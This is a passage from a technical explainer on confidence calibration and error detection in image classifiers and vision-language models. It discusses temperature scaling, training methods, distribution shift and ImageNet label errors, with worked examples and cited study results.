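| Hesitant and right | 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.203 | 0.226 |
| Hesitant and wrong | 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.303 | 0.276 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.903 | 0.662 |

Lowering a classifier's confidence worsens the score of every right answer and improves the score of every wrong one, so the effect on the average depends on how many there are of each. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 answers at 0.95 confidence and 813 are right. Temperature scaling calibrates it by lowering its confidence to 0.813, and its average Brier loss falls from 0.171 to 0.152. If 950 had been right, the classifier would already have been calibrated. The same temperature would then have made it underconfident and raised the loss from 0.048 to 0.066.

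The extra hesitation on right answers is justified, because an answer from a group that is right 81% of the time deserves a confidence of 0.81, whether or not it turns out to be right. If a review costs a clinic a tenth as much as an unnoticed error, the clinic would have accepted all 1,000 answers at a confidence of 0.95 and missed 187 errors. At 0.81 it refers them all for review, which costs as much as 100 unnoticed errors. The clinic could have got the same result by raising its threshold above 0.95, but it would have had to know that the confidences were too high.

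A single temperature can't correct both overconfidence at some confidence levels and underconfidence at others. Suppose the classifier that was right on 70% of its answers at 0.6 confidence and 80% of those at 0.9 has two classes. A temperature of about 1.6 lowers 0.9 to the correct 0.8, but it also lowers 0.6 to 0.56, where the classifier was already underconfident. A developer can spot this problem in advance by measuring overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

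With two classes, scaling never changes how answers rank by confidence, so it doesn't affect AUROC for failures or AURC. With more classes, the ranking can change. Suppose the classifier labels one picture with 0.60 confidence and splits the remaining 0.40 evenly between two other classes. It labels a second picture with 0.58 confidence and gives the remaining 0.42 to one other class. At a temperature of 2, the first confidence falls to 0.46 and the second to 0.54. Softening the probabilities raises small ones relative to large ones, so a remainder spread over several classes gains more.

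These changes do little for failure detection. The experiments come from *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) and an extended version, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). In six combinations of network and dataset, fitting the temperature on held-out pictures lowered AUROC by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Even choosing the temperature on the test pictures themselves, which a developer could never do in practice, raised AUROC by less than 0.3 points.

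### Training a network to be less confident

Other methods change the training so that the network is less confident from the start. Developers use them for the same purpose as recalibration, although they aren't recalibration in the strict sense.

Label smoothing changes the target probabilities used in training. Ordinarily, the target is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) gives a three-class example in which the targets become 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The training loss for a picture labelled this way is lowest at a confidence of 0.9, so training doesn't push the confidence any higher, however easy the picture is.

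Mixup blends two training pictures pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportions. If the result is 70% cat and 30% dog, the network should give "cat" a probability of 0.7. The network therefore trains on many pictures for which high confidence would be wrong.

Focal loss, which researchers designed for finding objects in pictures, changes how much each picture counts. It multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the network gets more confident in the true class:

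$$-(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\,\ln p_y$$

With $\gamma = 2$, the focal loss factor is 0.2025 when the true class has a probability of 0.55 but only 0.0025 at 0.95. Once the network does well on a picture, raising its confidence further barely lowers the loss. Zhu and colleagues note that focal loss isn't strictly proper. With two classes and a label that has a 95% chance of being right, the expected focal loss at $\gamma = 2$ is lowest at a stated confidence of about 0.75 rather than 0.95.

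So focal loss rewards understated confidence, whereas the trust score rewards overstated confidence. Label smoothing has the same bias as focal loss for confident answers. Focal loss and label smoothing can both improve calibration because they counteract the overconfidence that ordinary training often produces. They could worsen calibration on a network that was already calibrated or underconfident.

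### Lower calibration error, more overlap

Zhu and colleagues tested whether training networks in these ways also makes their errors easier to detect. They trained several network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times each from different random starts, and compared each method with ordinary training.

The methods improved calibration. On CIFAR-10, mixup lowered the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet from 4.14% to 2.97%, and focal loss lowered it to 1.60%. For DenseNet, another widely used design, the ECE fell from 2.96% to 1.39% with mixup and 1.36% with focal loss. Zhu and colleagues report larger improvements on CIFAR-100, where focal loss reduced the ResNet's ECE from 14.98% to 5.66% and DenseNet's from 8.00% to 1.35%.

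Separation between right and wrong answers mostly got worse. The average accuracies and AUROCs for CIFAR-10 in the table below come from the 2024 paper. The AUGRC values are calculated from those averages with the formula in the previous section, then multiplied by 1,000. Lower AUGRC is better.

| Network and training | Accuracy | AUROC for failures | AUGRC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, ordinary | 94.3% | 0.901 | 6.9 |
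| ResNet-110, mixup | 94.7% | 0.862 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-110, label smoothing | 93.9% | 0.814 | 12.6 |
| ResNet-110, focal loss | 93.9% | 0.907 | 7.3 |
| WideResNet, ordinary | 95.9% | 0.931 | 3.5 |
| WideResNet, mixup | 96.7% | 0.908 | 3.5 |
| WideResNet, label smoothing | 95.9% | 0.836 | 7.3 |
| WideResNet, focal loss | 96.0% | 0.922 | 3.8 |
| DenseNet, ordinary | 94.8% | 0.931 | 4.8 |
| DenseNet, mixup | 94.9% | 0.899 | 6.2 |
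| DenseNet, label smoothing | 94.6% | 0.828 | 10.3 |
| DenseNet, focal loss | 94.3% | 0.927 | 5.5 |

Zhu and colleagues say popular calibration methods hinder more than they help. That is clearly true of label smoothing, which at least nearly doubled every network's AUGRC. The case against mixup is weaker because it also made the networks more accurate. On WideResNet, the extra accuracy made up for the poorer separation, and on CIFAR-100 mixup improved AURC for three of the four networks in the 2023 paper. Focal loss did little damage on CIFAR-10. Effects were generally smaller on CIFAR-100, where label smoothing lowered the ResNet's AUROC by about 2 points, compared with 9 on CIFAR-10.

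The researchers also set a threshold that 95% of right answers would pass and counted the wrong answers that would pass too. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, 45.0% of errors passed with ordinary training, 44.8% with label smoothing and 41.2% with mixup. By this measure, label smoothing did no harm and mixup may have helped, although both had lowered AUROC considerably. The additional overlap between right and wrong answers must therefore lie among the more confident ones. It would hardly affect a clinic that refers only its least confident 8% of pictures, but it could badly affect a laboratory that automates only its 50 most confident answers, because label smoothing leaves more errors near the top of the confidence ranking.

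The pattern also holds for larger images. The researchers found it on ImageNet with an 18-layer ResNet in 2023 and with ResNet-50 in 2024. However, both results come from the same group and use network designs from before 2023. Earlier work by Wang and colleagues, which the 2023 paper cites, offers some support. They found that temperature scaling was less effective at improving networks trained with such methods, which would make sense if the training had removed information that a later adjustment could not restore.

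### Why the overlap grows

Zhu and colleagues explain that these methods reduce overconfidence by penalising confidence across all the pictures. Average confidence on right answers falls, and the network loses information about how hard each picture is. Label smoothing, for example, sets the same target of 0.9 for the sharp airplane and a slightly less clear one. Ordinary training would separate the two by continuing to raise confidence on the easier picture, but smoothing does not. Differences among the network's most confident answers then depend more on chance variation in training than on the pictures.

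The 2023 paper supports this explanation by reporting that ECE fell over all answers but rose for right answers alone. The rise is weaker evidence than it seems because, as the first section showed, even a perfectly calibrated classifier looks underconfident on its right answers. A network that becomes less overconfident will therefore usually look worse by this measure, even when nothing has gone wrong. The fall in AUROC is much better evidence, because lowering every confidence without changing their order would leave AUROC unchanged.

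In the extended paper, Zhu and colleagues put the argument in terms of proper scores. The expected loss of a classifier under a strictly proper score splits into three parts:

$$\text{loss} = \text{calibration} + \text{grouping} + \text{irreducible}$$

The calibration part comes from confidences that don't match the share of right answers at each confidence level. The grouping part comes from giving the same confidence to pictures that the classifier has different chances of getting right. The irreducible part would remain even if the classifier gave the true probabilities.

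If every answer the calibrated classifier gives at 0.6 or 0.9 really has that chance of being right, its average Brier loss of 0.165 is entirely irreducible. If its developers replace every confidence with 0.75, the calibration part stays at zero, but the grouping part rises to 0.0225 and the total loss to 0.1875. A method that lowers ECE can increase the grouping part without anyone noticing. Reporting the Brier or log score beside ECE gives some protection, because those two scores include all three parts.

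### Making right and wrong answers easier to separate

A classifier can still have both good calibration and good separation. Zhu and colleagues improved both by training networks to find flat minima, which are sets of weights (the network's adjustable numbers) where the training loss is low and stays low if the weights change slightly. They reason that a right answer that stays the same under such changes must lead the other classes by a comfortable margin, whereas many wrong answers lead only narrowly.

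The method combines two existing techniques. Stochastic weight averaging uses the average of the weights from several late stages of training. At each step, sharpness-aware minimisation finds the small change in the weights that would increase the loss most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss even after that change. The table gives the results for the combination.

| Network and dataset | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, flat minima | ECE, ordinary | ECE, flat minima |
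|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.908 | 0.938 | 4.14% | 0.50% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.932 | 0.954 | 2.71% | 0.43% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 0.850 | 0.872 | 15.71% | 3.41% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.895 | 7.19% | 6.07% |

The average confidence gap between right and wrong answers widened, because confidence fell on the wrong answers but remained mostly intact on the right ones. Accuracy also improved. Either technique alone produced most of the gain in AUROC. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet reached an AUROC of 0.937 with each.

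The researchers also found that near the end of ordinary training, the ResNet's accuracy on test pictures kept rising while its AUROC fell. Stopping early would separate right answers from wrong ones better but leave the network less accurate. When training sought flat minima, the decline in AUROC largely disappeared.

The margin explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't prove it, since the two techniques also change other things about the network. Both techniques also require retraining, so they don't help a hospital that has bought a finished classifier.

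### Lowering confidence only on likely errors

Gharoun and colleagues start with a network that has already been trained. They object that existing methods adjust every answer in the same way, and propose first sorting the answers into those that are probably right ("putatively correct") and those that are probably wrong.

The true label of a new picture is unknown, so the sorting relies on similarity. The method compares the picture with held-out pictures whose labels are known, using the features that the network computes for each. It then applies conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses scores on labelled examples to determine which labels are plausible for a new one. Answers in the probably-right group go through isotonic regression, the rising step function described earlier. For the other group, a modified version lowers the confidence towards its minimum, where all classes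 have equal probability. Neither adjustment changes the predicted labels.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two larger networks, BiT and CoAtNet. They report fewer confident errors than with plain isotonic regression or focal loss, and an ECE competitive with both.

A lower count of confident errors is not enough to show that the sorting works, and the count of confident right answers has to be reported with it. With two classes and a cutoff of 0.95, a temperature of 2 would reclassify as hesitant every answer with a confidence between 0.95 and 0.997, right or wrong. The cutoff also matters. Gharoun and colleagues discuss thresholds on entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread, and state that with two classes an entropy below 0.1 requires a confidence of about 0.93. Their formula gives about 0.987, which is a much stricter definition of a confident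 answer.

Better sorting makes fewer right answers hesitant for each wrong answer it catches. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives 1,000 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 900 are right. A good sorter puts 60 of the 100 wrong answers in the probably-wrong group, while a poor one puts only 20 there. Both also include 45 right answers. The developer can then lower the whole group's confidence to the minimum of 0.10 or set it to the group's actual share of right answers. In both cases, the remaining answers get a confidence equal to their own share of right answers. The table shows the average Brier losses.

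| Sorter | All answers left at 0.9 | Probably-wrong group at 0.10 | Probably-wrong group at its true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (60 wrong, 45 right) | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.064 |
| Poor (20 wrong, 45 right) | 0.090 | 0.110 | 0.087 |

With the good sorter, 43% of the probably-wrong group is right, so a confidence of 0.43 would match the group's accuracy. Setting it to 0.10 is still better than leaving the answers alone, but loses some of the information the sorter provides. With the poor sorter, 69% of the group is right, and setting the confidence to 0.10 is worse than leaving the answers alone. Gharoun and colleagues are right that adjusting a wrong answer's probability can't make it right, but this doesn't justify giving the lowest possible confidence to every answer labeled probably wrong, since some of those answers are right with the good sorter and most are right with the poor one.

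Setting the group's confidence to 0.10 rather than 0.69 might not matter to a clinic with cheap reviews. If a review costs 0.1, the clinic should refer the group at either confidence, and even the poor sorter reduces the total cost from 100 to 86.5. If a review costs 0.5, the clinic should accept answers at 0.69. Pushing them to 0.10 sends them to a physician and raises the total cost from 100 to 112.5. A developer who doesn't know the users' thresholds should therefore recalibrate each group to its own share of right answers.

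A sorter has to add information that the confidence doesn't already contain. On ImageNet, Shin and Kim's CANARY, which also relies on similarity to labelled pictures, separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than softmax confidence did. Larger gains may be possible on other data, but a sorter that finds 60% of the errors among answers of equal confidence would be exceptional.

Typicalness-aware learning, a method from 2024, adjusts confidence during training. It estimates how typical each training picture is of its class and pushes the network less towards high confidence on unusual ones. The training pictures are labelled, so the correct answers are known. But unusual pictures aren't always hard to classify. A network that learns to give low confidence to cats photographed from above will also do so when it labels them correctly, which doesn't help a user who overrides low-confidence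 answers.

Like CANARY, a sorter based on similarity can miss an error when the picture looks typical of the wrong class. For the horse on the highway, it would likely put the answer "car" in the probably-right group and leave the confidence in that answer high.

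## Newer classifiers and unfamiliar images

Developers usually fit a temperature to held-out pictures from the same source as the training pictures. The pictures a classifier receives in use may differ from these because they are darker, come from other cameras or show patients from another country. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. Several networks designed since 2022 are underconfident on familiar pictures, whereas work published between 2017 and 2019 suggested that neural networks are overconfident on them and become more so under shift. The newer networks' underconfidence changes how recalibration affects them under shift.

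In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues corrupted test pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring them, each at five strengths. Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the corruption increased. On the corrupted ImageNet pictures, a ResNet-50 had a median ECE of 0.102. The median was 0.072 with a temperature fitted on clean pictures, and 0.032 with an ensemble of ten separately trained networks whose outputs were averaged.

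Two years later, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 networks and got more encouraging results. The newest designs were more accurate and better calibrated than older ones, and their calibration declined more slowly as images differed more from the training data. Larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones of the same design on familiar images, but mostly better on heavily corrupted ones. It seemed that improving accuracy would also improve calibration.

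### Six networks on ImageNet

Hekler and colleagues tested whether that trend had continued by comparing three older networks (ResNet-50, a Vision Transformer and a Swin Transformer) with three from 2022 and 2023 (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. The others are transformers, which cut a picture into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another.

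| | ConvNeXt | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.2% | 81.8% |
| ECE | 0.094 | 0.038 |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 0.016 | 0.021 |

ConvNeXt was more accurate, but its ECE was more than twice as high because it was underconfident. BEiT and EVA were also underconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every level, its average confidence was only about 0.77. Scaling with a single temperature removed most of its calibration error, so its confidences were mainly too low overall. More flexible methods, such as isotonic regression, reduced the error further on these images. Temperature scaling hardly changed the Swin Transformer's calibration error.

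Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be an advantage in medicine, where caution is often preferable. That is true only if reviewers have time for the extra cases referred to them. A clinic that wants more caution can instead raise its confidence threshold for referral and keep the classifier's confidences accurate.

The study doesn't establish why the newer networks are underconfident. Hekler and colleagues list the design, the pretraining (earlier training on a larger collection) and the training methods as possible causes. Pretraining alone probably isn't the cause, because the Vision Transformer was pretrained too. Methods that hold confidence down during training, such as label smoothing and mixup, are strong candidates, but testing this would require training the same network with and without each one. The study also included only one version of each design, so its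 six networks are weak evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and calibration. The underconfidence itself is better supported, since it appeared in all three newer networks and with different numbers of bins.

### How calibration error can fall while errors increase

The researchers then tested the same networks on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. Ninety-five came from ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and heavy compression, at five strengths. The other two were ImageNet-V2, which contains 10,000 newer pictures collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A, which contains 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

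On ImageNet-V2, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks but fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. The newer networks' ECE also fell on ImageNet-C as the corruption got heavier, even though they made more errors.

Both results occur because accuracy usually falls further than confidence under shift. This makes an overconfident network more overconfident. In an underconfident network, the gap between accuracy and confidence first closes, and the network becomes overconfident only if accuracy keeps falling faster. The invented figures below are for an underconfident network under increasing corruption. The last two columns show the same network after its developers recalibrated it on familiar pictures, assuming for simplicity that this adds 0.09 to its average confidence at every level of corruption.

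| Pictures | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Recalibrated confidence | Recalibrated confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.09 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Mildly corrupted | 0.77 | 0.72 | −0.05 | 0.81 | +0.04 |
| Moderately corrupted | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.77 | +0.09 |
| Heavily corrupted | 0.50 | 0.57 | +0.07 | 0.66 | +0.16 |

The original network's calibration error (ECE) can fall from 0.09 to zero between the first row and the third, while its error rate rises from 14% to 32%. A developer who looked only at ECE would conclude that the network works better on corrupted pictures. The Brier loss doesn't have this problem. If every answer had the average confidence, the right-or-wrong Brier loss would rise from 0.13 to 0.22.

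On ImageNet-A, calibration got much worse for the older networks, stayed about the same for the newer ones, and improved slightly for ConvNeXt. This is weaker evidence than the other results because of how the pictures were chosen. As the first section explained, any classifier looks overconfident on a group of its own wrong answers, and ImageNet-A consists almost entirely of pictures that ResNet-50 gets wrong. Other networks probably share some of its mistakes, so the selection may make them look overconfident too, though less so. The pictures in ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2 weren't chosen this way.

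### When recalibration backfires

In the table, recalibration makes the network perfectly calibrated on familiar pictures and slightly better on mildly corrupted ones. On moderately and heavily corrupted pictures it does harm, because the original underconfidence had been offsetting the effect of the shift. In general, if recalibration adds an amount $\delta$ to the average confidence, it brings confidence closer to accuracy only while

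$$\text{accuracy} - \text{confidence} > \frac{\delta}{2}$$

With $\delta = 0.09$, the network must still be underconfident by more than 0.045.

EVA showed this effect clearly. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest corruption strength and by 0.034 at the highest. The other recalibration methods also worsened its calibration, even on ImageNet-V2. ConvNeXt, which was more persistently underconfident, benefited from recalibration on ImageNet-V2 but not on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer improved on both. Recalibration lowers an overconfident network's confidence, which is usually the right direction under shift.

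If the best temperature on familiar pictures is below 1, it raises confidence, so the developer should test it on some shifted pictures before relying on it. Even under severe shift, though, the newer networks had lower ECEs after recalibration than the older ones did, so backfiring is no reason to return to older networks.

### The reversal on medical images

ImageNet pictures come from the web, and the newer networks had been trained on millions of similar ones. Hekler and colleagues wanted to know whether their findings would hold in medicine, where there is less data and the pictures look much more alike. They further trained ResNet, ConvNeXt, BEiT and the Vision Transformer, all already trained on ImageNet, on four image collections.

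| Pictures | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | Benign or malignant |
| Chest X-rays of children | 5,586 | Pneumonia or not |
| Skin lesions | 10,015 | Seven types |
| Retinal scans | 109,309 | Four classes |

On all four, the two convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. On ImageNet, however, ConvNeXt was much worse calibrated than the Vision Transformer, so a hospital that chose between them by ImageNet calibration could have picked the worse one.

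The favourable behaviour under shift also disappeared. When the researchers applied 15 kinds of corruption to the skin pictures, ECE rose with the error rate for all four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the earlier robustness came from training, especially on vast numbers of similar pictures, and not from the networks' design.

They attribute the convolutional networks' advantage to how well small filters suit the edges and textures that matter in medical pictures. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The smallest collection also has too few pictures for a precise ranking. If 150 of the breast pictures were available for testing, each of 15 equal bins would hold ten answers, and a perfectly calibrated classifier with 90% accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance alone. The agreement across all four collections, one of them very large, is more convincing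 than any single result.

### Natural shifts in eight tasks

Software produced most of the shifts in that study. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied naturally occurring shifts, training 420 networks on eight tasks. The shifted images included mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides with a different stain and photographs from wildlife cameras in new places.

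Some networks started from random weights, and others from foundation models, which are large networks that have already learned general visual features from huge collections of pictures. The networks based on foundation models were clearly better calibrated under shift with every recalibration method tested, and they were also better calibrated on familiar pictures. A comparison of networks of different sizes suggested that the reason was their pretraining rather than their larger size. Their advantage was larger in the Brier score than in ECE, partly because they were also more accurate.

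On five of the eight tasks, the researchers found that methods that improved calibration on shifted pictures made it worse on familiar ones. This can happen when, for example, a classifier is right on 90% of familiar pictures and 70% of shifted ones, but cannot tell the two kinds apart and so gives both the same confidence.

| Confidence | Error on familiar pictures | Error on shifted pictures |
|---|---|---|
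| 0.90 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |

Moving the confidence closer to the accuracy on one kind of picture moves it equally far from the accuracy on the other. The best compromise depends on how common the shifted pictures are. If they make up a quarter of the total, 85% of all answers are right, so the confidence should be 0.85. Avoiding this trade-off requires adjusting the confidence in response to the shift. Roschewitz and colleagues tested a method that adjusts the temperature for each picture according to its distance from familiar ones, but it helped on some tasks, did harm on others and often made little difference.

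The most reliable method for a single network was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the pictures used for recalibration, about one for every ten ordinary pictures. No label is right for a texture photograph, so fitting to them presumably lowers confidence. This helps on shifted pictures but can worsen calibration on familiar ones. With the textures added, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed specifically for shift. Adding them might also have prevented EVA's problem, a temperature that raised confidence, but neither study tested this.

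The texture photographs often made ensembles worse. Averaging several networks already lowers confidence where they disagree, so lowering it further may make it too low. Roschewitz and colleagues got their best overall results by starting several networks from foundation models, recalibrating each with ordinary temperature scaling, and then averaging them.

They also found that training with label smoothing and a penalty on probabilities concentrated in one class did well without recalibration, with the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. The study judged calibration by ECE and the Brier score. A developer who plans to refer low-confidence answers should still check failure detection separately, since label smoothing damaged it badly in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

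### Classifiers that match pictures to text

The networks described so far have one output for each class they learned in training. A vision-language model learns from pictures and text together, and a user can turn it into a classifier by writing a list of labels. The best-known example, CLIP, learned from 400 million pictures with accompanying text. It converts a picture into a list of numbers, does the same for phrases such as "a photo of a dog", and measures how closely each phrase matches the picture. It then divides these similarities by a small temperature, typically 0.01, and uses softmax to turn the results into probabilities.

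Such a small temperature turns slight differences in similarity into high confidence. If "dog" and "seaplane" are the only labels and their similarities differ by 0.02, the confidence is 0.88; if they differ by 0.13, it is 0.999998. The confidence also depends on the user's list of labels. If the picture shows a horse and "horse" isn't on the list, the probabilities still add up to 1, and the classifier may answer "dog" with near certainty.

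Minderer and colleagues, however, found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy on ImageNet. In *Language as a Label* (2025), a small study of everyday postures, a single temperature brought the confidence of CLIP-type models closer to their accuracy. It worked less well for SigLIP, a similar model trained to score each image-text pair separately. Adapting CLIP can also worsen its calibration. *O-TPT* (2025) warns that tuning CLIP's text phrases during use, without labelled pictures, may make it overconfident and so increase calibration error.

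*To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well CLIP's softmax confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The last column of the table below gives the share of wrong answers that pass a confidence threshold set to accept 95% of the right ones.

| Test pictures | Accuracy | AUROC for failures | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
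| ImageNet | 66.7% | 0.810 | 72.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.2% | 0.797 | 71.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 50.1% | 0.767 | 77.1% |

Out of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, this threshold would accept about 633 right answers and 242 wrong ones. The share of right answers would rise only from 67% to 72%, so a clinic would gain little from it. Many of the accepted errors may not have very high confidence scores, since a threshold that passes nearly all right answers can be low. These figures describe only the ranking of the answers, so they can't show whether CLIP is overconfident.

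Dong and colleagues improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones by comparing each picture with 16 labelled pictures of the class CLIP chose. If the picture doesn't resemble them, the combined confidence falls. On ImageNet, the share of wrong answers accepted dropped from 72.7% to 64.0%. The gain was larger on ten specialised collections, where the average fell from 70.1% to 54.5%. The method is less useful if the labelled pictures contain the same misleading cue that led to the errors. On a collection in which the background is correlated with the type of bird, the method's advantage narrowed when the comparison pictures came from the biased training set.

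### Confidence stated in words

Other vision-language models generate text, and a user can ask them to include a confidence score with the answer. This number is part of the generated text and doesn't come from a softmax over the possible classes.

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, tested such models on questions about pictures, a broader task than classification. On a set of difficult questions from many subjects, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 65.0% of the time, with an ECE of 0.321. The models of this type were overconfident over a wide range. If GPT-4.1 was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 0.97. OpenAI's o3, which can work with the picture while reasoning, was right 73.7% of the time, with an ECE of 0.047. Its calibration was worse on one set of mathematical questions, where it was right half the time, with an ECE of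 0.242.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the better calibration to reasoning with images. They tested only two models that reason this way, both from OpenAI, so other differences in training could also be responsible. The figures may not hold for the newer models that have since replaced the ones in the study.

Some confident errors concern things that aren't in the picture. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models stated almost 100% confidence in objects they had hallucinated. *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (2025) describes stated confidence about objects as an unsolved problem, though its training method reduced the calibration error. For *VL-Calibration* (2026), researchers checked 1,000 answers by hand and found that most high-confidence errors came from visual details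 that the model had misperceived or that didn't exist. In others, the model had relied on what is usually true instead of on the picture, as the invented classifier did with the horse on the highway. However, the researchers counted any confidence above 0.40 as high, so many of these errors might count as hesitant elsewhere.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* gives the clearest example from a classification task. The study used about 100 food photographs, each with four possible labels, and degraded them in ways that phone cameras often do. On clean pictures, the small model Qwen2-VL-2B was right 99% of the time. On very dark, noisy versions, it was right 22% of the time, about the same as guessing, but its average stated confidence was still 0.87.

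The study also recorded an internal confidence, the average probability that the model gave to each piece of text in its answer. This often separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the stated confidence did. Under strong glare, where the model gave about 13 wrong answers, the internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.69 for the stated confidence. The gap was wider on clean pictures, but that comparison means very little because only one answer was wrong. On dark pictures, the internal confidence failed too. It fell by less than 0.06 while accuracy fell by 0.77, and its AUROC of 0.62 was not clearly better than chance.

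Temperature scaling made matters worse, as it had with EVA. A temperature of 0.5 worked best on clean pictures, where it lowered ECE from 0.090 to 0.002, but it raised ECE on the dark pictures from 0.650 to 0.756. The two-class formula from the previous section accounts for almost exactly this increase. At that temperature, a confidence of 0.87 becomes 0.98, which is 0.76 above the accuracy of 0.22. A higher threshold wouldn't have helped either, because confidence barely differed between the clean and dark pictures. The study therefore recommends that developers check a picture's quality before giving it to the model.

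## When the label is wrong or the image is ambiguous

Every measure described so far treats the test label as correct, so a confident answer that differs from the label counts as a confident error even when the label is wrong. This happens often on ImageNet, which supplied many of the results in earlier sections.

### Three ways a label can fail

ImageNet's organisers searched the web for pictures of each class, then asked online workers whether each picture showed it. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that the workers never saw alternative labels. The workers therefore accepted some wrong labels that looked plausible on their own. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) found a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car" in *Are we done with ImageNet?*. If a classifier answers "feather boa" for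 the feather boa image with 0.97 confidence, the test counts this correct answer as a confident error.

A label can also be correct but incomplete. Many pictures, like the one of the cluttered desk in the first section, show several objects that each have their own ImageNet class. One picture labelled "mouse" also shows objects from at least 11 other classes, including a printer and an iPod.

Other labels fail because two classes mean nearly the same thing, such as "laptop" and "notebook". If the choice between two such labels is arbitrary and each is equally common, no classifier can get more than half of those pictures right on average. A calibrated classifier will not give either label high confidence, however clear the photograph is.

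### How many ImageNet labels are affected

Beyer and colleagues collected suggested labels from several networks. At least one network disagreed with the original label for 24,889 of the 50,000 validation pictures, so they asked five people to judge each suggestion and allowed a picture to have more than one correct label. About 29% of the re-annotated pictures showed several objects or belonged to a class with a synonym. The original label was among the new ones for only 90.0% of the pictures, while two of the networks predicted one of the new labels for about 90.5%.

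ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.1% with the original labels to 82.9% with the new ones, so more than a quarter of its apparent errors disappeared. Part of the rise may come from dropping 3,163 images that had no label left after the review.

Other estimates of the share of pictures that show several classes are somewhat lower. Kisel and colleagues put it at 15% to 21% of the validation set. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) had annotators choose all the relevant labels for 10,000 pictures, and a later paper gives its estimate as 20%.

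Reviewers also often disagree with one another. Kisel and colleagues compared earlier re-labelling studies and found that more than one study had covered 57% of the validation images, but the studies gave identical labels for only 33% of the whole set. Where they agreed, the original label was correct nearly 94% of the time.

Some classes are labelled much less accurately than average. An expert re-labelled four classes of similar animals for Kisel and colleagues and found the following shares of correct labels in the validation set.

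| Class | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Mink | 68% |
| Weasel | 44% |
| Polecat | 32% |
| Black-footed ferret | 2% |

Only one picture in the last class shows a black-footed ferret. Most of the others show domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own. A classifier that recognised black-footed ferrets perfectly would therefore score very poorly on this class.

### Reviewing the errors of strong classifiers

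Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined every error that a network with three billion parameters made on a part of ImageNet for which experts had already approved several labels per picture. A panel of five researchers still judged 298 of the 676 apparent errors (44%) to be correct answers, unclear cases or the fault of the original label. The panel got similar results for a second network and for newer pictures.

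| Apparent errors reviewed | Number | Correct, unclear or badly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| First network, ImageNet | 676 | 44% |
| First network, sample from ImageNet-V2 | 100 | 47% |
| Second network, answers not reviewed before | 198 | 46% |

The share would be higher if the review had started from the original single labels. The first network was 89.5% accurate on those labels, which would mean about 1,900 errors on a set of this size. Only 378 errors remained after the review, so very roughly four out of five apparent errors were not clear mistakes.

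Better labels reduce the number of errors a lot but leave some serious ones. The panel called 41% of the remaining errors "major", meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one of these, the network labelled pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle".

Vasudevan and colleagues did not break these results down by confidence. Their reviewing tool displayed the network's confidence beside its answer, which could have made the panel more willing to accept confident answers.

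### Why bad labels gather among confident errors

There is a simple reason to expect bad labels to be most common among the confident errors. A classifier makes few real errors at high confidence, so even a small number of bad labels can outnumber them. If a calibrated classifier has confidence $c$ and a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong at every confidence level, the share of its apparent errors that are really right answers is

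$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon}{c\,\varepsilon + (1-c)}$$

This assumes that a wrong answer never happens to match a wrong label. With 5% of labels wrong, 1,000 answers at each level would give these results:

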